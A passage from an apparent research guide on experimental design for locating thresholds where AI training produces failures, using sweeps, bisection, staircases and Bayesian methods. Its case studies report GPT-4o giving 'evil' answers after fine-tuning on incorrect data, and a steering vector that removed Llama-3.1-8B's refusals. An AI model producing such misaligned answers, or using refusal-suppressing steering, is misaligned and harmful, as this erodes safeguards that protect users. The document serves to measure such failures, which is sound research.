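A sweep whose range leaves out the threshold produces no estimate, and widening the range to guard against this loses little precision. By the same formula, extending the maze sweep from five factors of ten to seven, with the same 48 runs, widens the interval only from a factor of 2.1 to about 2.4.

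Uniform draws on the plain scale are less informative. If the team knows the steepness of the curve, its interval is about a factor of 2.6 either way. If it also has to estimate the steepness, which is more realistic, the interval grows to a factor of about 3.9. It grows because nearly all the informative runs are on one side of the midpoint, where a change in steepness looks much like a shift of the curve. Log-uniform runs cover both sides, so they lose almost no precision when the steepness is unknown.

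| Design with 48 runs | Interval if the steepness is known | Interval if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws on the plain scale | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.9 |
| Eight seeds at each power of ten | factor of 2.4 | factor of 2.4 |
| Log-uniform draws or logarithmic grid | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.1 |
| 24 runs at each of the two best settings | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| All runs at the true midpoint | factor of 1.4 | no reliable estimate |

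These figures are approximate. According to *Finite Sample Properties of A-Optimal Designs* (2020), information-based calculations for logistic curves may be crude in small samples. This applies especially to uniform draws on the plain scale, where the team would see only two or three failures in 48 runs on average, and none about 7% of the time.

Plain uniform draws do far worse if the threshold is lower than expected. With a midpoint at a share of 0.001, they give 1/47 as much information as log-uniform draws. With the plain draws, all 48 agents would succeed more than 90% of the time, and the team might conclude that its training method never produces the failure. Log-uniform draws would do as well as before, since the transition still lies within their range.

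Researchers often use something close to eight seeds at each power of ten, and in the maze example this locates the midpoint almost as precisely as 48 different shares would. But it is risky if the transition is steep. With s = 0.05, nearly all eight agents would fail at 0.01 and nearly all would succeed at 0.1. The team would know only that the midpoint lies somewhere in that tenfold range, whereas 48 different shares would locate it to within a factor of about 1.4.

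### The best settings for a logistic curve

The table's "two best settings" come from a classical result. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, look for the design that estimates a logistic curve's midpoint and steepness most precisely, meaning the one with the smallest joint confidence region for the two parameters (D-optimality). That design puts half the runs at the setting where the probability is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. These settings are 1.54s on either side of the midpoint. A review, *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, describes a proof that no design with more settings can do better by this criterion.

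The two settings lie between the midpoint, where runs give no information about the steepness, and the extremes, where they give little about either parameter. In the maze example, the best shares are about 0.012 and 0.073. About 17 runs divided between these two shares would give as much information about the midpoint as all 48 log-uniform runs.

The team could find these shares only if it already knew the curve. If it guessed a midpoint of 0.003 instead of 0.03, it would put its runs at about 0.0012 and 0.0073, and the expected result would be 46 failures and only two successes. The team could then tell that its guess was too low, but not by how much.

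A wrong guess about the steepness can be just as damaging. Atkinson and Woods calculate a design's efficiency relative to the best design for the true curve, so a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many runs for the same precision. Efficiency falls to 58% if the true curve is twice as steep as the guess, and to 5.7% if it is four times as steep, in which case the design needs more than 17 times as many runs. Overestimating the steepness reduces efficiency less, to 75% if the true curve is half as steep as the guess and 42% if it is a quarter as steep.

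The maze example shows why the errors differ. Suppose the team puts 24 runs at each of its two best shares, but the true s is 0.0625 instead of 0.25. The failure probability is then 99.8% at a share of 0.012 and 0.2% at 0.073. About nine times in ten, every run at the lower share would fail and every run at the higher share would succeed. The team would have used 48 runs to find a bracket that two runs could have found. If the curve were instead less steep than expected, both settings would still produce a mixture of results. A team that trusts its guess about the midpoint but is unsure of the steepness should therefore place its settings closer together than its best guess suggests.

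Using more than two settings also helps when the curve is very uncertain. Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, replaced the single guess about the curve with a probability distribution. When the distribution was narrow, designs based on the single guess kept over 99.99% of the achievable efficiency. When it was wide, the best designs for a logistic curve had three settings, and the two-setting design kept 93% to 94% of the achievable efficiency.

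That result and the 5.7% use different benchmarks, so the large gap between them may be less reassuring than it sounds. Atkinson and Woods compare a design with the best one for someone who knows the true curve. Idais compares it with the best fixed design for someone who is equally unsure, which also does poorly when the curve turns out to be unusual. Idais's percentages also may not apply to a threshold search, because the central guess in the example puts the midpoint outside the range of settings, which a threshold search tries to avoid.

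Two settings also aren't enough to test whether the curve is logistic, since a logistic curve can match almost any pair of failure rates. A third setting allows at least some check. Atkinson and Woods generally recommend settings where the probability is between 15% and 85%. In the maze example, about 8 of 48 log-uniform runs would fall in that range. With eight seeds at each power of ten, none of the runs would, because the failure probability falls from 87% at 0.01 to 11% at 0.1.

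### Two grids that missed the change

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested how much incorrect data GPT-4o can tolerate in fine-tuning. They used code and advice on finance, health and law, and made 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of each training set incorrect. For each of the three advice subjects, they made separate sets with obvious and subtle errors. Each set had 6,000 examples, and they trained on each one with three seeds, for 105 runs.

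These five mixes are evenly spaced in log-odds, since each step triples the ratio of bad examples to good ones. That is a sensible choice when the threshold's location is unknown. The table shows the share of answers that a judge rated as evil, on questions outside the training subject.

| Incorrect data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
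|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% and 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

With subtle legal errors, the whole rise took place between 75% and 90% bad data. The paper tested no mixes in that range, so the results don't show whether the rate jumped or rose gradually. Nine of the 15 runs for each training set used mixes with 50% bad data or less, where the rate was always zero. The paper gives one figure per mix, without the spread across the three seeds, so a rate of 9.5% could mean three slightly misaligned models or a single badly misaligned one.

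Ouyang and colleagues could have covered the gap with the same number of runs by using 15 different mixes at equal steps in log-odds from 10% to 90%. Three of these mixes would have fallen inside the gap, at about 78%, 83% and 87%. They would have given up repeated runs at each mix, but a fitted curve could still have combined the results of neighbouring mixes.

The paper draws conflicting conclusions about small amounts of bad data. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data badly damages performance in the training subject but not moral alignment. The results section calls the effect on both insignificant, while the discussion says that dangerous and misaligned answers became ten times as common. The tables fit the results section best. They show no evil answers at these mixes, and the code models gave poor or dangerous answers to 3% to 5% of coding questions, compared with 4%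 for the original GPT-4o. The health results can't settle the conflict, because their alignment table repeats the finance figures exactly. Any threshold taken from this study should therefore be based on the tables, not on the advice about 10% to 25%.

The second case is a study of activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how behavior changes with the strength of the vector, or dose, when a model is chatting and when it is working as an agent. Steering requires no training, but estimating the midpoint of the dose-response curve raises the same problem as in a training sweep.

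Before collecting new data, Pinto checked whether an earlier set of experiments could supply the midpoints. In one of them, a vector meant to suppress refusals left Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal rate of 72% at dose 4 and zero at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The rest of the drop happened between doses 4 and 8, so doses 12, 16 and 32 added almost no information.

Pinto's rule was to fit a curve only if, in both chat and agent use, the grid had at least five doses, spanned at least a factor of four and had doses on both sides of the midpoint. Of 25 earlier grids that covered both uses, only one passed. The Llama grid failed because it had only four doses in agent use. Pinto notes that a fifth dose outside the gap would have satisfied the rule without adding any information about the midpoint.

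A rule based on results would avoid this loophole. For example, a team could require at least three settings with measured failure rates between 15% and 85%. In the maze example, five shares spread over a factor of four around 0.03 would have failure probabilities from 77% down to 23%, so Pinto's rule would work well there. For a curve five times as steep, the outermost shares would provide almost no information.

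Settings that are too extreme can also produce a misleading threshold, as they did in Pinto's data. With OLMo-2-7B in agent use, a vector meant to increase refusals raised the measured effect to nearly 100% at dose 30. At dose 43 the effect vanished, because only about 1% of the model's answers were still coherent. The curve fitted this collapse as the transition, with a midpoint at 37, a dose that Pinto had not tested. Pinto excluded the case. A training sweep can go wrong in the same way if models at one end of the range lose the skills that the test requires, so a team should measure capability at every setting before fitting a curve to the failures.

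For the new experiments, Pinto ran a pilot in chat alone to find roughly where the change occurred, then chose the doses for the full grid.

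## Adaptive search along one hyperparameter

Pinto's pilot is a small example of an adaptive design, in which researchers use earlier results to choose later runs. The maze team could use one to avoid using most of its 48 runs on shares where nearly all agents fail or nearly all succeed. But it would have to wait for results between rounds, and a misleading early result could lead it to test the wrong shares.

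### Bisection

Suppose first that the failure probability jumps from 1 to 0 at some share. The team lists 50 candidate shares, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and trains one agent at the middle one. If the agent fails, the threshold lies at a higher share, and the team discards the lower half of the list. If the agent succeeds, the team discards the upper half. It then repeats the process with the remaining shares. Because six runs can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 possibilities, they are enough to find the two neighbouring shares on either side of the threshold, while a grid would need all 50 runs.

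When seeds differ, a single run can send the search in the wrong direction. If 70% of seeds fail at a given share, the threshold lies at a higher share, but about 30% of single runs will succeed and send the search lower. The team can reduce this risk by training several agents at each share and taking a majority vote, and six rounds of 8 seeds use exactly 48 runs. At this share, the vote is wrong 22% of the time with 3 seeds and 13% of the time with 8, if the team breaks ties at random. Seven seeds would work as well as eight, because the eighth can affect the vote only by creating a tie.

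The table follows a search that halves the maze team's range exactly, assuming that every earlier vote was right.

| Round | Share tested | Failure probability | Chance of a wrong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 98% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.056 | 25% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.013 | 80% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.027 | 54% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.039 | 39% | 26% |
| 6 | 0.033 | 46% | 42% |

All six votes are right in only about 23% of searches, so the final bracket, from 0.027 to 0.033, is too narrow to trust. A wrong vote in the last three rounds usually leaves the estimate within a factor of 1.7 of the threshold. In about one search in ten, a wrong vote in round 2 or 3 puts the estimate off by a factor of two or more, because bisection never returns to a range it has discarded.

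Later votes can reveal an early mistake. If the team wrongly discards everything below 0.056, nearly all its later agents will succeed, and each vote will point back towards 0.056. When several votes in a row point the same way, the team has good reason to retest the share where the search last changed direction.

The votes also discard information, since a 5–3 result counts as much as an 8–0 result. The centre of the final bracket is typically off by about 0.15 on the log scale, hardly better than the 0.16 from 48 log-uniform runs. If the team fits a logistic curve to all 48 results, the 95% interval narrows to a factor of about 1.5 either way. The search chooses useful values to test, but the team should estimate the threshold from all the runs.

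### Staircases

A staircase moves one step at a time and never discards any part of the range. According to *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (Oron, 2007), researchers developed the method in the 1940s and still use it to test the sensitivity of explosives. It has also spread to fields such as anaesthesiology and metal fatigue.

To run a staircase, the maze team fixes a step size, such as a quarter of an order of magnitude, and trains one agent. The team then moves the share of distinguishing levels one step for the next agent, up if the last one failed and down if it succeeded. Most agents fail at low shares, so the staircase tends to climb there, and it tends to descend at high shares. It settles around the share where the two moves are equally likely, which is the 50% threshold.

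The team starts at a share of 0.003, the middle of the range, and reaches the transition after about four failures. After that, about five runs in six use shares between 0.018 and 0.056. The average run is 80% as informative as one exactly at the midpoint of the transition, and a logistic curve fitted to all 48 results again gives an interval of about a factor of 1.5 either way.

For a rarer failure, the team can make the rule asymmetric. It lowers the share, which raises the risk, only after six clean runs in a row at the same share. After any failure, it raises the share at once. Either move resets the count. If p is the failure probability at a share, the chance of six clean runs there is (1 − p)⁶, and the two moves balance when this chance is one half. For a rule that requires k clean runs, the balance point is

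p = 1 − (1/2)^(1/k)

With k = 6 this is 10.9%, which the maze agents reach at a share of about 0.1. A target of 1% would require 69 clean runs in a row, more than the team's whole budget.

The starting point matters more for this version. From a share of 1, the staircase needs at least 24 runs to reach 0.1, because each of the four steps takes six runs without a failure. From 0.01 it needs about nine runs on average, because a single failure moves it up. Doctors in early drug trials prefer to approach the target from the safe side because a failure can harm a patient, but a failed maze agent harms nobody, so the team can start on the risky side, at 0.01.

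A biased-coin staircase can target any failure rate t. After a clean run, it raises the risk with probability t/(1 − t) and otherwise repeats the same setting. For a 10% failure rate, that probability is one in nine. The trial *Determination of the 90% effective dose of propofol* uses this rule for sedation during endoscopy, raising the dose after each failure and lowering it with 11% probability after each success. Oron proves that, for the same target, requiring k clean runs in a row concentrates the runs more tightly than the biased coin does.

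Large steps reach the transition sooner, but small steps keep later runs closer to it. Some researchers start with large steps and halve the step size at the first reversal, when a result first differs from the previous one. Oron reports that this did not reliably improve results in simulations.

*A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* criticizes biased-coin designs as inefficient because they rely on the latest results and ignore earlier ones. They do ignore earlier results when choosing the next setting, but a curve fitted at the end can use every run. The advantage of designs that refit a curve after each result is therefore in which settings they choose to run.

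### Stochastic approximation

In a staircase, the steps stay the same size, so the search keeps wandering around the threshold. In stochastic approximation they shrink. If xₙ is the setting of the nth run on the log scale, and yₙ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the next setting is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (c/n) · (yₙ − t)

where t is the target failure probability and c is a constant that the team chooses. With t = 0.5 and c = 1, the first result moves the setting by half a factor of ten and the tenth by a twentieth. With t = 0.1, a failure moves it nine times as far as a success, so the moves balance where 10% of runs fail.

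The best c for large n is 1 divided by the steepness of the curve at the threshold. For the 50% threshold of a logistic curve, this is 4s, which is 1 in the maze example. The long-run standard error is then 2s/√n, the smallest the information formula allows. The team doesn't know s, however, so it has to guess c. If c is four times the best value, the long-run error is about 1.5 times as large. If c is less than half the best value, the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

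Even the best c can fail in a short search. If the maze team starts at a share of 0.00001 with c = 1, 48 failures in a row would bring it only to about 0.0017, because the steps shrink before it reaches the transition. Reaching 0.03 would take nearly 600 runs. Stochastic approximation is more suitable when the team already has a rough estimate of the threshold.

### Probabilistic bisection

Probabilistic bisection keeps a probability distribution over where the threshold might be. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, describe the basic method, which assumes that each result points in the right direction with a known probability, say 70%:

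1. Start with a distribution that is even over the whole range.
2. Train an agent at the median, the point with half the probability on each side.
3. Multiply the probability on the side the result points to by 1.4 (twice 70%) and on the other side by 0.6 (twice 30%).
4. Find the new median and repeat.

In the maze example, the first agent trains at a share of 0.003 and almost certainly fails. The upper half of the range now has 70% of the probability, and the median moves to 0.016. Ordinary bisection would have jumped to 0.056. If the second agent succeeds, the median moves back to 0.005, and further successes can take it below 0.003. An early mistake therefore wastes some runs but doesn't rule out the right answer.

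If the accuracy really is the same everywhere, the error shrinks exponentially. But near the threshold of a gradual curve, about half the agents fail and the results are hardly better than coin flips. If the team still treats them as 70% accurate, it will become too confident. Frazier and colleagues solve this problem by repeating runs at the median until the results clearly favour one direction. After m runs, the number of failures must differ from the number of successes by at least

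√(2m · (ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

The chance of choosing the wrong direction is then at most γ/2.

For a 20% chance of error, γ is 0.4, and even unanimous results take six runs to reach this boundary. Where 70% of agents fail, the average lead doesn't reach it until 64 runs, so the maze team could use its entire budget on one share. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error eventually shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n counts all the runs. However, Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017) report in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* that this version performs poorly on small budgets.

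Rodriguez and Ludkovski instead use batches of a fixed size and estimate the accuracy at each setting from the size of the majority. This estimate is too high near the threshold. At a setting where half the seeds fail, for example, the majority in a batch of eight averages 64%. To keep such errors from building up, they recommend choosing some settings at random from the distribution instead of always testing the median.

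Probabilistic bisection converges faster than stochastic approximation when the jump at the threshold is sharp. Results stay informative right up to the threshold, so the error shrinks exponentially with the total number of runs, n, rather than as 1/n.

### How many runs a noisy search needs

So far the maze example has relied on a logistic curve. Karp and Kleinberg (2007) proposed a more general model, which *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies further. The model has n settings in order, and the failure probability never falls from one to the next, but the curve can otherwise have any shape. For the maze, the team would list the shares from high to low. The task is to find two neighbouring settings between which the failure probability comes within a tolerance h of the target t.

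Gretta and Price give an algorithm that, for small h, needs about

(2t(1 − t)/h²) · ln n

runs, and prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case when n is large. With t = 0.5, h = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 50 × 6.9, or about 345 runs. Without noise, bisection would need 10. The number of settings matters little, since going from 1,000 to a million only doubles the total. The tolerance matters much more, because halving it quadruples the total.

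The formula leaves out lower-order terms, which are not small at realistic sizes. In their experiments, Gretta and Price used 28% of their samples on steps the formula doesn't include. The 345 is therefore a guide to how the number of runs grows, and a real search would need more than that.

Gretta and Price's comparison with older methods shows that such formulas can mislead at practical sizes. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms need fewer samples than bisection with repeated tests as n grows without limit, but their constants are so large that they need more at any practical size. For 1,000 settings, one of the older algorithms needed more than 2.9 million samples, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000. Gretta and Price's own algorithm overtakes bisection with repeated tests only at about 1,000 settings, so a team with 50 candidate settings has no reason to avoid the simpler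 method.

For 50 settings and a tolerance of 0.2, the formula gives about 49 runs, close to the maze team's budget. In the maze example, that tolerance covers failure probabilities from 30% to 70%, or shares within a factor of 1.6 of the midpoint. The other designs do slightly better on this curve because it is easier than the worst case, in which the failure probability is 30% everywhere on one side of the threshold and 70% everywhere on the other. In the maze example, nearly every agent far from the midpoint correctly shows which side the threshold is on.

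Finding where the failure rate crosses a low threshold takes many runs in this model too. A team would need about 440 runs to find where it crosses 10%, to within 4 percentage points, among 50 settings.

### Coarse-to-fine search

A simpler approach is to do two fixed sweeps, with the second near the apparent transition. In the maze example, the team could use 12 runs for a coarse sweep and 36 for a fine one.

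The team spreads the 12 runs evenly over the five factors of ten and fits a curve. By the information formula, these runs contribute about 10 units of information, enough to locate the midpoint to within a factor of about 2 (one standard error). The team then spreads 36 runs over one factor of ten centred on this estimate. These typically add about 100 units, so the final 95% interval is about a factor of 1.5 either way. A log-uniform design would need around 140 runs to match this precision. Putting all 48 runs at the true midpoint would give a factor of about 1.4, the best any design could achieve with that many runs.

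The advantage of adaptive search grows as the transition narrows. With n runs spread evenly over a range of length L, the standard error is √(sL/n), while the lower limit for any design is 2s/√n. Dividing s by four only halves the error of the fixed design, because fewer of its runs land inside the transition, but it divides the limit by four, because adaptive runs can be placed closer together. To match the limit, a fixed design needs L/(4s) times as many runs, which is 5 times as many when s = 0.25 and 25 times when s = 0.05.

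| Design with 48 runs | Interval if s = 0.25 | Interval if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One even sweep | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.4 |
| 12 coarse runs, then 36 fine | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.2 |
| Limit for any design | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.07 |

The same pattern appears in statistical theory that doesn't assume a logistic curve. Tang, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Two-Stage Plans for Estimating a Threshold Value of a Regression Function*, use isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never changes direction. With one sweep, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs. A second sweep near the estimate can improve the rate to n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many. For a sharp jump, the rate improves from 1/n to almost 1/n². Mallik, Banerjee and Michailidis (2014), in *M-estimation in multistage sampling procedures*,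 explain that sampling near the estimate helps because a threshold is a local feature of the curve, so runs far from it contribute little to the estimate.

The split into 12 coarse runs and 36 fine ones also comes from this theory. If q is the share of runs in the first sweep, the final error for isotonic regression is smallest when (1 − q) · q^(1/3) is largest, which happens at q = 1/4. This result assumes a large budget. In an example with 80 observations, Tang and colleagues chose an even split instead. If the maze team used 24 coarse runs and 24 fine ones, the interval would widen only slightly, to a factor of about 1.6, and the second sweep would be less likely to miss the threshold.

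With 12 coarse runs, the first estimate is off by more than half an order of magnitude about one time in eight, and the fine sweep then doesn't include the midpoint. Tang and colleagues reduce this risk by making the fine sweep cover a 99% confidence interval from the first stage. In the maze example, that sweep would span about 1.7 orders of magnitude and also give a final interval of about a factor of 1.6, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

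Their example with 80 observations also shows how a second stage can go wrong. They used data on 1,477 cars to estimate the horsepower at which fuel efficiency falls to 30 miles per gallon. In the full data, this was about 187. With isotonic regression, one sweep gave an interval from 136 to 301, and two sweeps gave a narrower one from 149 to 226. Fitting a straight line in the second stage instead gave an interval from 146 to 173, which does not contain 187. The maze team should likewise check that its fitted curve agrees with the failure rates in the fine sweep.

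### Waiting and parallel runs

All these adaptive designs give the maze team about the same precision, but they take very different amounts of time. The table assumes that each run takes 30 hours, as in CoinRun, and that the team can train all the agents in a round at once. The intervals come from a logistic curve fitted to all 48 maze results.

| Design with 48 runs | Rounds | Total time | Interval |
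|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform draws | 1 | 30 hours | factor of 2.1 |
| Coarse-to-fine | 2 | 60 hours | factor of 1.5 |
| Bisection with 8 seeds | 6 | 7.5 days | factor of 1.5 |
| Staircase | 48 | 60 days | factor of 1.5 |

Two rounds provide most of the benefit. But a team with only eight processors needs at least six rounds to finish 48 runs under any design, so it can adapt after every round without losing time.

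Testing several settings at once also speeds up a search when the measurements have no noise. Seven settings divide the range into eight cells, and seven more inside the cell that contains the threshold divide that cell into eight again. Two rounds and 14 runs therefore narrow the threshold to one of 64 cells. For the same precision, bisection takes six rounds of one run each, and a grid takes one round of 63 runs. In general, k settings per round for r rounds give (k + 1)^r cells.

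Staircases can also run in parallel. The team trains six agents at one share, lowers the share if all six succeed and raises it if any fail. The target is still 10.9%, and 48 runs take eight rounds. The one-at-a-time version moves as soon as an agent fails, so at the target it needs about 4.6 runs per step on average instead of 6. Frazier and colleagues expect probabilistic bisection to adapt readily to parallel computing, and say that parallelizing stochastic approximation is more complicated.

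### When the curve changes direction

These methods assume that the failure rate only rises or only falls as the hyperparameter increases. If the rate changes direction, as in Zhao and colleagues' counting task, they may find only one of two crossings.

Bisection can also miss a failure. Suppose maze agents failed only at shares between 0.003 and 0.03. Agents at both ends of the range would succeed, so a team that checked only the ends would find no bracket to search. A coarse sweep of 12 runs would put two or three inside the failing region. This is a good reason to start with a coarse sweep even if the team plans to use bisection or a staircase afterwards.

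A loss of capability can cause the same problem. In Pinto's steering experiment, refusals vanished at dose 43 because the answers were incoherent. A staircase that started at that dose and raised it whenever refusals were missing would keep moving away from the transition. The team should therefore test capability in every round of an adaptive search, not only before the final fit.

The curve may also never reach the target. If 15% of maze agents failed even at a share of 1, the chance of six clean runs in a row would be at most 38% at any share. A staircase aimed at 10.9% would drift to the safe end of the range and mostly stay there. The team should then investigate that setting with repeated runs rather than report it as the threshold.

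## Bayesian designs, for one hyperparameter and for several

Probabilistic bisection keeps a distribution over possible thresholds but uses only whether each result suggests a higher or lower threshold. A Bayesian design keeps a distribution over whole failure curves, so a surprising result changes the estimate more than an expected one. This approach also works when several hyperparameters vary together and the threshold becomes a boundary.

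Most of the evidence for Bayesian designs comes from psychophysics, drug trials and physics. Langosco, Shah, Abdel Sadek, Souly, Ouyang and their colleagues all used fixed lists of settings, so their sweeps can't show how well a Bayesian design would work on an alignment failure.

### Updating a set of possible curves

The team starts by listing the curves it considers possible. In the maze example, it could combine 51 midpoints, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from 0.00001 to 1, with eight scales from 0.05 to 1, which makes 408 logistic curves. It then gives each curve a starting probability. These probabilities form the prior. A flat prior treats all the curves as equally likely. The team then repeats four steps:

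1. Choose a share of distinguishing levels.
2. Train an agent at that share and record whether it fails.
3. Multiply each curve's probability by the chance of that result according to the curve.
4. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

The new probabilities form the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next run.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the scale is known to be 0.25 and only three midpoints are possible. The team trains an agent at a share of 0.03, and it fails. The chance of failure at that share is 1.8% if the midpoint is 0.003, 50% if it is 0.03 and 98.2% if it is 0.3.

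| Possible midpoint | Probability before the run | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 65% |

The team can use the full list to get the distribution of the midpoint by adding up the probabilities of all curves that share each midpoint. Each curve also has its own 10% threshold, so the same list gives a distribution for that threshold without more runs, as long as the true curve is close to logistic.

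### Two rules for choosing the next run

The simplest rule is to test at the current best estimate of the threshold. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes an early example from psychophysics, QUEST, which puts every trial at the current Bayesian estimate. King Smith (1994) compared three definitions of that estimate (the most probable value, the mean and the median) and also tried choosing the trial that would leave the smallest expected variance.

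The team can instead choose the run with the greatest expected information. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the distribution,

H = −Σ q · log₂ q

where q is the probability of each curve and the sum covers all the curves. For each possible setting, it works out what the entropy would be after a failure and after a success. The expected information is

H(now) − [P(failure) · H(after a failure) + P(success) · H(after a success)]

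In the example with three midpoints, the most probable one is now 0.3. A run at that share would provide 0.22 bits of information on average, while a run at 0.095, halfway between 0.03 and 0.3 on the logarithmic axis, would provide 0.44 bits. If the midpoint is 0.3, an agent run at 0.3 has a 50% chance of failing. At 0.095, an agent fails 88% of the time if the midpoint is 0.3 and 12% of the time if it is 0.03, so the result distinguishes these two midpoints much better.

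As the distribution narrows, the two rules choose similar settings if the steepness is known. If it is unknown, the information rule also chooses settings on both sides of the midpoint, because runs exactly at the midpoint provide no information about steepness. Many psychophysicists instead fix the steepness in advance. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* explains that estimating it takes many more trials, but that a wrong fixed value can bias the threshold estimate.

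Kontsevich and Tyler introduced the information rule to psychophysics in 1999 as the Psi method. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* compares it with ZEST, which tests at the mean of the posterior and assumes a fixed steepness. In simulations of 60 to 120 trials, both had a median bias below 1% and were clearly more precise than a fixed grid of nine intensities. A variant called psi-marginal, which counts only information about the threshold, did better than either and was about as precise with 60 trials as the original Psi method with 120. The same change would suit a team that needs only the threshold.

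The simulated participants had to choose between two answers, so they could be right half the time by guessing. This makes each trial less informative than a training run whose failure probability goes from 0 to 1. At the best setting, the run provides about 2.8 times as much information, so the maze team's 48 runs are comparable to about 130 of these trials.

A Bayesian design would still help the maze team little when sweeping one hyperparameter, because a coarse sweep followed by a fine one already comes close to the best precision possible with 48 runs and needs only two rounds.

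The results also depend on which curves the methods include. In some simulations, performance rose with intensity and then fell again. When the methods included only rising curves, their median bias exceeded 4,000%, so the typical estimate was more than 40 times the true threshold. Adding curves that could fall reduced the bias to below 5%. With 120 trials, the two best methods did no worse when they included these curves but performance never fell. A team that suspects a loss of capability at one end of its range should include curves that can fall from the start.

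A Bayesian design can also report a threshold where none exists. The researchers simulated participants who answered at random. With the more flexible list of curves, the original Psi method failed to recognize these participants more than 21% of the time, while psi-marginal missed about 4% of them with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120. The equivalent in a training sweep would be a failure unrelated to the hyperparameter.

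### Designs that settle too early

The best-estimate rule is popular among statisticians who design early cancer trials, which look for the highest dose with an acceptable rate of toxic reactions. Testing at the best estimate should also give most patients a suitable dose. In *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Oron and Hoff (2018) examined how such designs behave with few patients and noted that most actual trials still used an older, simpler protocol.

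Oron and Hoff compared three designs in simulated trials, with a target of a 30% rate of toxic reactions. Each trial had 32 patients, treated in pairs, and six possible doses. They simulated 1,000 sets of patients for each of six scenarios, which had different correct doses. The continual reassessment method is Bayesian and fits a curve with one unknown parameter. The cumulative cohort design has no curve or prior and stays at a dose while its observed toxicity rate is between 20% and 40%. The third design is a staircase that raises the dose if neither patient in a pair has a toxic reaction and otherwise lowers it.

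| Correct dose | Continual reassessment | Cumulative cohort | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | 51% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| 4 | 59% | 46% | 48% |
| 5 | 47% | 43% | 45% |
| 6 | 29% | 49% | 55% |

The table shows how often each design identified the correct dose. The averages are all between 52% and 54%, so the more sophisticated designs had no overall advantage in finding the threshold.

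They differed far more in how consistently they tested near it. When dose 3 was correct, the most common result with the continual reassessment method was that 11 of the 15 pairs after the first received that dose. But in 14% of trials, no more than two pairs received it, fewer than if the doctors had divided patients evenly among the doses. Every trial started at dose 2, but when that dose was correct, the method left it immediately in about a fifth of trials and never returned. The staircase usually gave the correct dose to five or six pairs, and the number rarely differed from that by more than two.

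To find the cause, Oron and Hoff took a fixed set of 32 patients and changed only the order in which they entered the trial. The variation was almost as large as before. The first few results strongly influence the estimate, and each later result shifts it less, often too little to move the trial to another dose. About half the trials gave the same dose five times in a row by the eighth pair, and 80% to 90% did so by the twelfth. Those that settled early were no more likely to have found the correct dose. So when a design keeps returning to the same share, that isn't evidence that it has found the threshold.

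This criticism applies to any design that always tests at its best estimate, Bayesian or not. The cumulative cohort design varied as much between trials as the continual reassessment method. Oron and Hoff exclude designs that seek information, but they note that seeking information and testing at the best estimate amount to the same rule when a curve has only one unknown parameter. A team that fixes the scale and uses the information rule could therefore have the same problem.

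The consequences are milder for a maze team than for a hospital. The team cares about the accuracy of its final estimate, not how many agents it trains at the threshold, and the designs were about equally accurate. But if it trains nearly all its agents at one share, it can't estimate the midpoint and the steepness separately. It can reduce this risk by treating the scale as unknown and starting with a few runs spread over the whole range. The Bayesian methods in the psychophysics comparison all began similarly, with 12 fixed intensities.

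### What a prior adds

A prior can also include knowledge from earlier experiments. In the information formula, a bell-shaped prior for the midpoint contributes 1 divided by its variance. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 on a log10 scale (about a factor of three), it contributes 1/0.5², or 4 units, as much as one run at the true midpoint.

A well-placed run in the maze example contributes about 3 units. Eight such runs provide 24 units, so the prior adds a sixth to that and narrows the 95% interval from a factor of 2.5 to 2.4. With 48 runs, which provide 144 units, the prior adds about 3% and hardly changes the interval.

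The prior helps more with choosing the settings. If the midpoint probably lies within a factor of ten of the team's guess, an even sweep needs to cover only two factors of ten instead of five. With 48 runs, this narrows the interval from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.6.

A wrong prior shifts the estimate towards its own centre, in proportion to its share of the total information. If the broad prior above is centred at ten times the true midpoint, the estimate is about 39% too high after 8 well-placed runs and 6% too high after 48. If the team had instead claimed to know the midpoint to within 0.1 on a log10 scale, the prior would contribute 100 units of information, as much as 33 runs. The estimate would then still be about 2.6 times the true value after 48 runs.

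Oron and Hoff tested this by running the continual reassessment method with three priors. When the highest dose was correct, the method found it in 41% of trials if the prior gave that dose a 15% probability, 29% if the prior gave it 5%, and 7% if the prior gave it 0.2%. Across all scenarios, changing the prior affected the results at least as much as changing the design.

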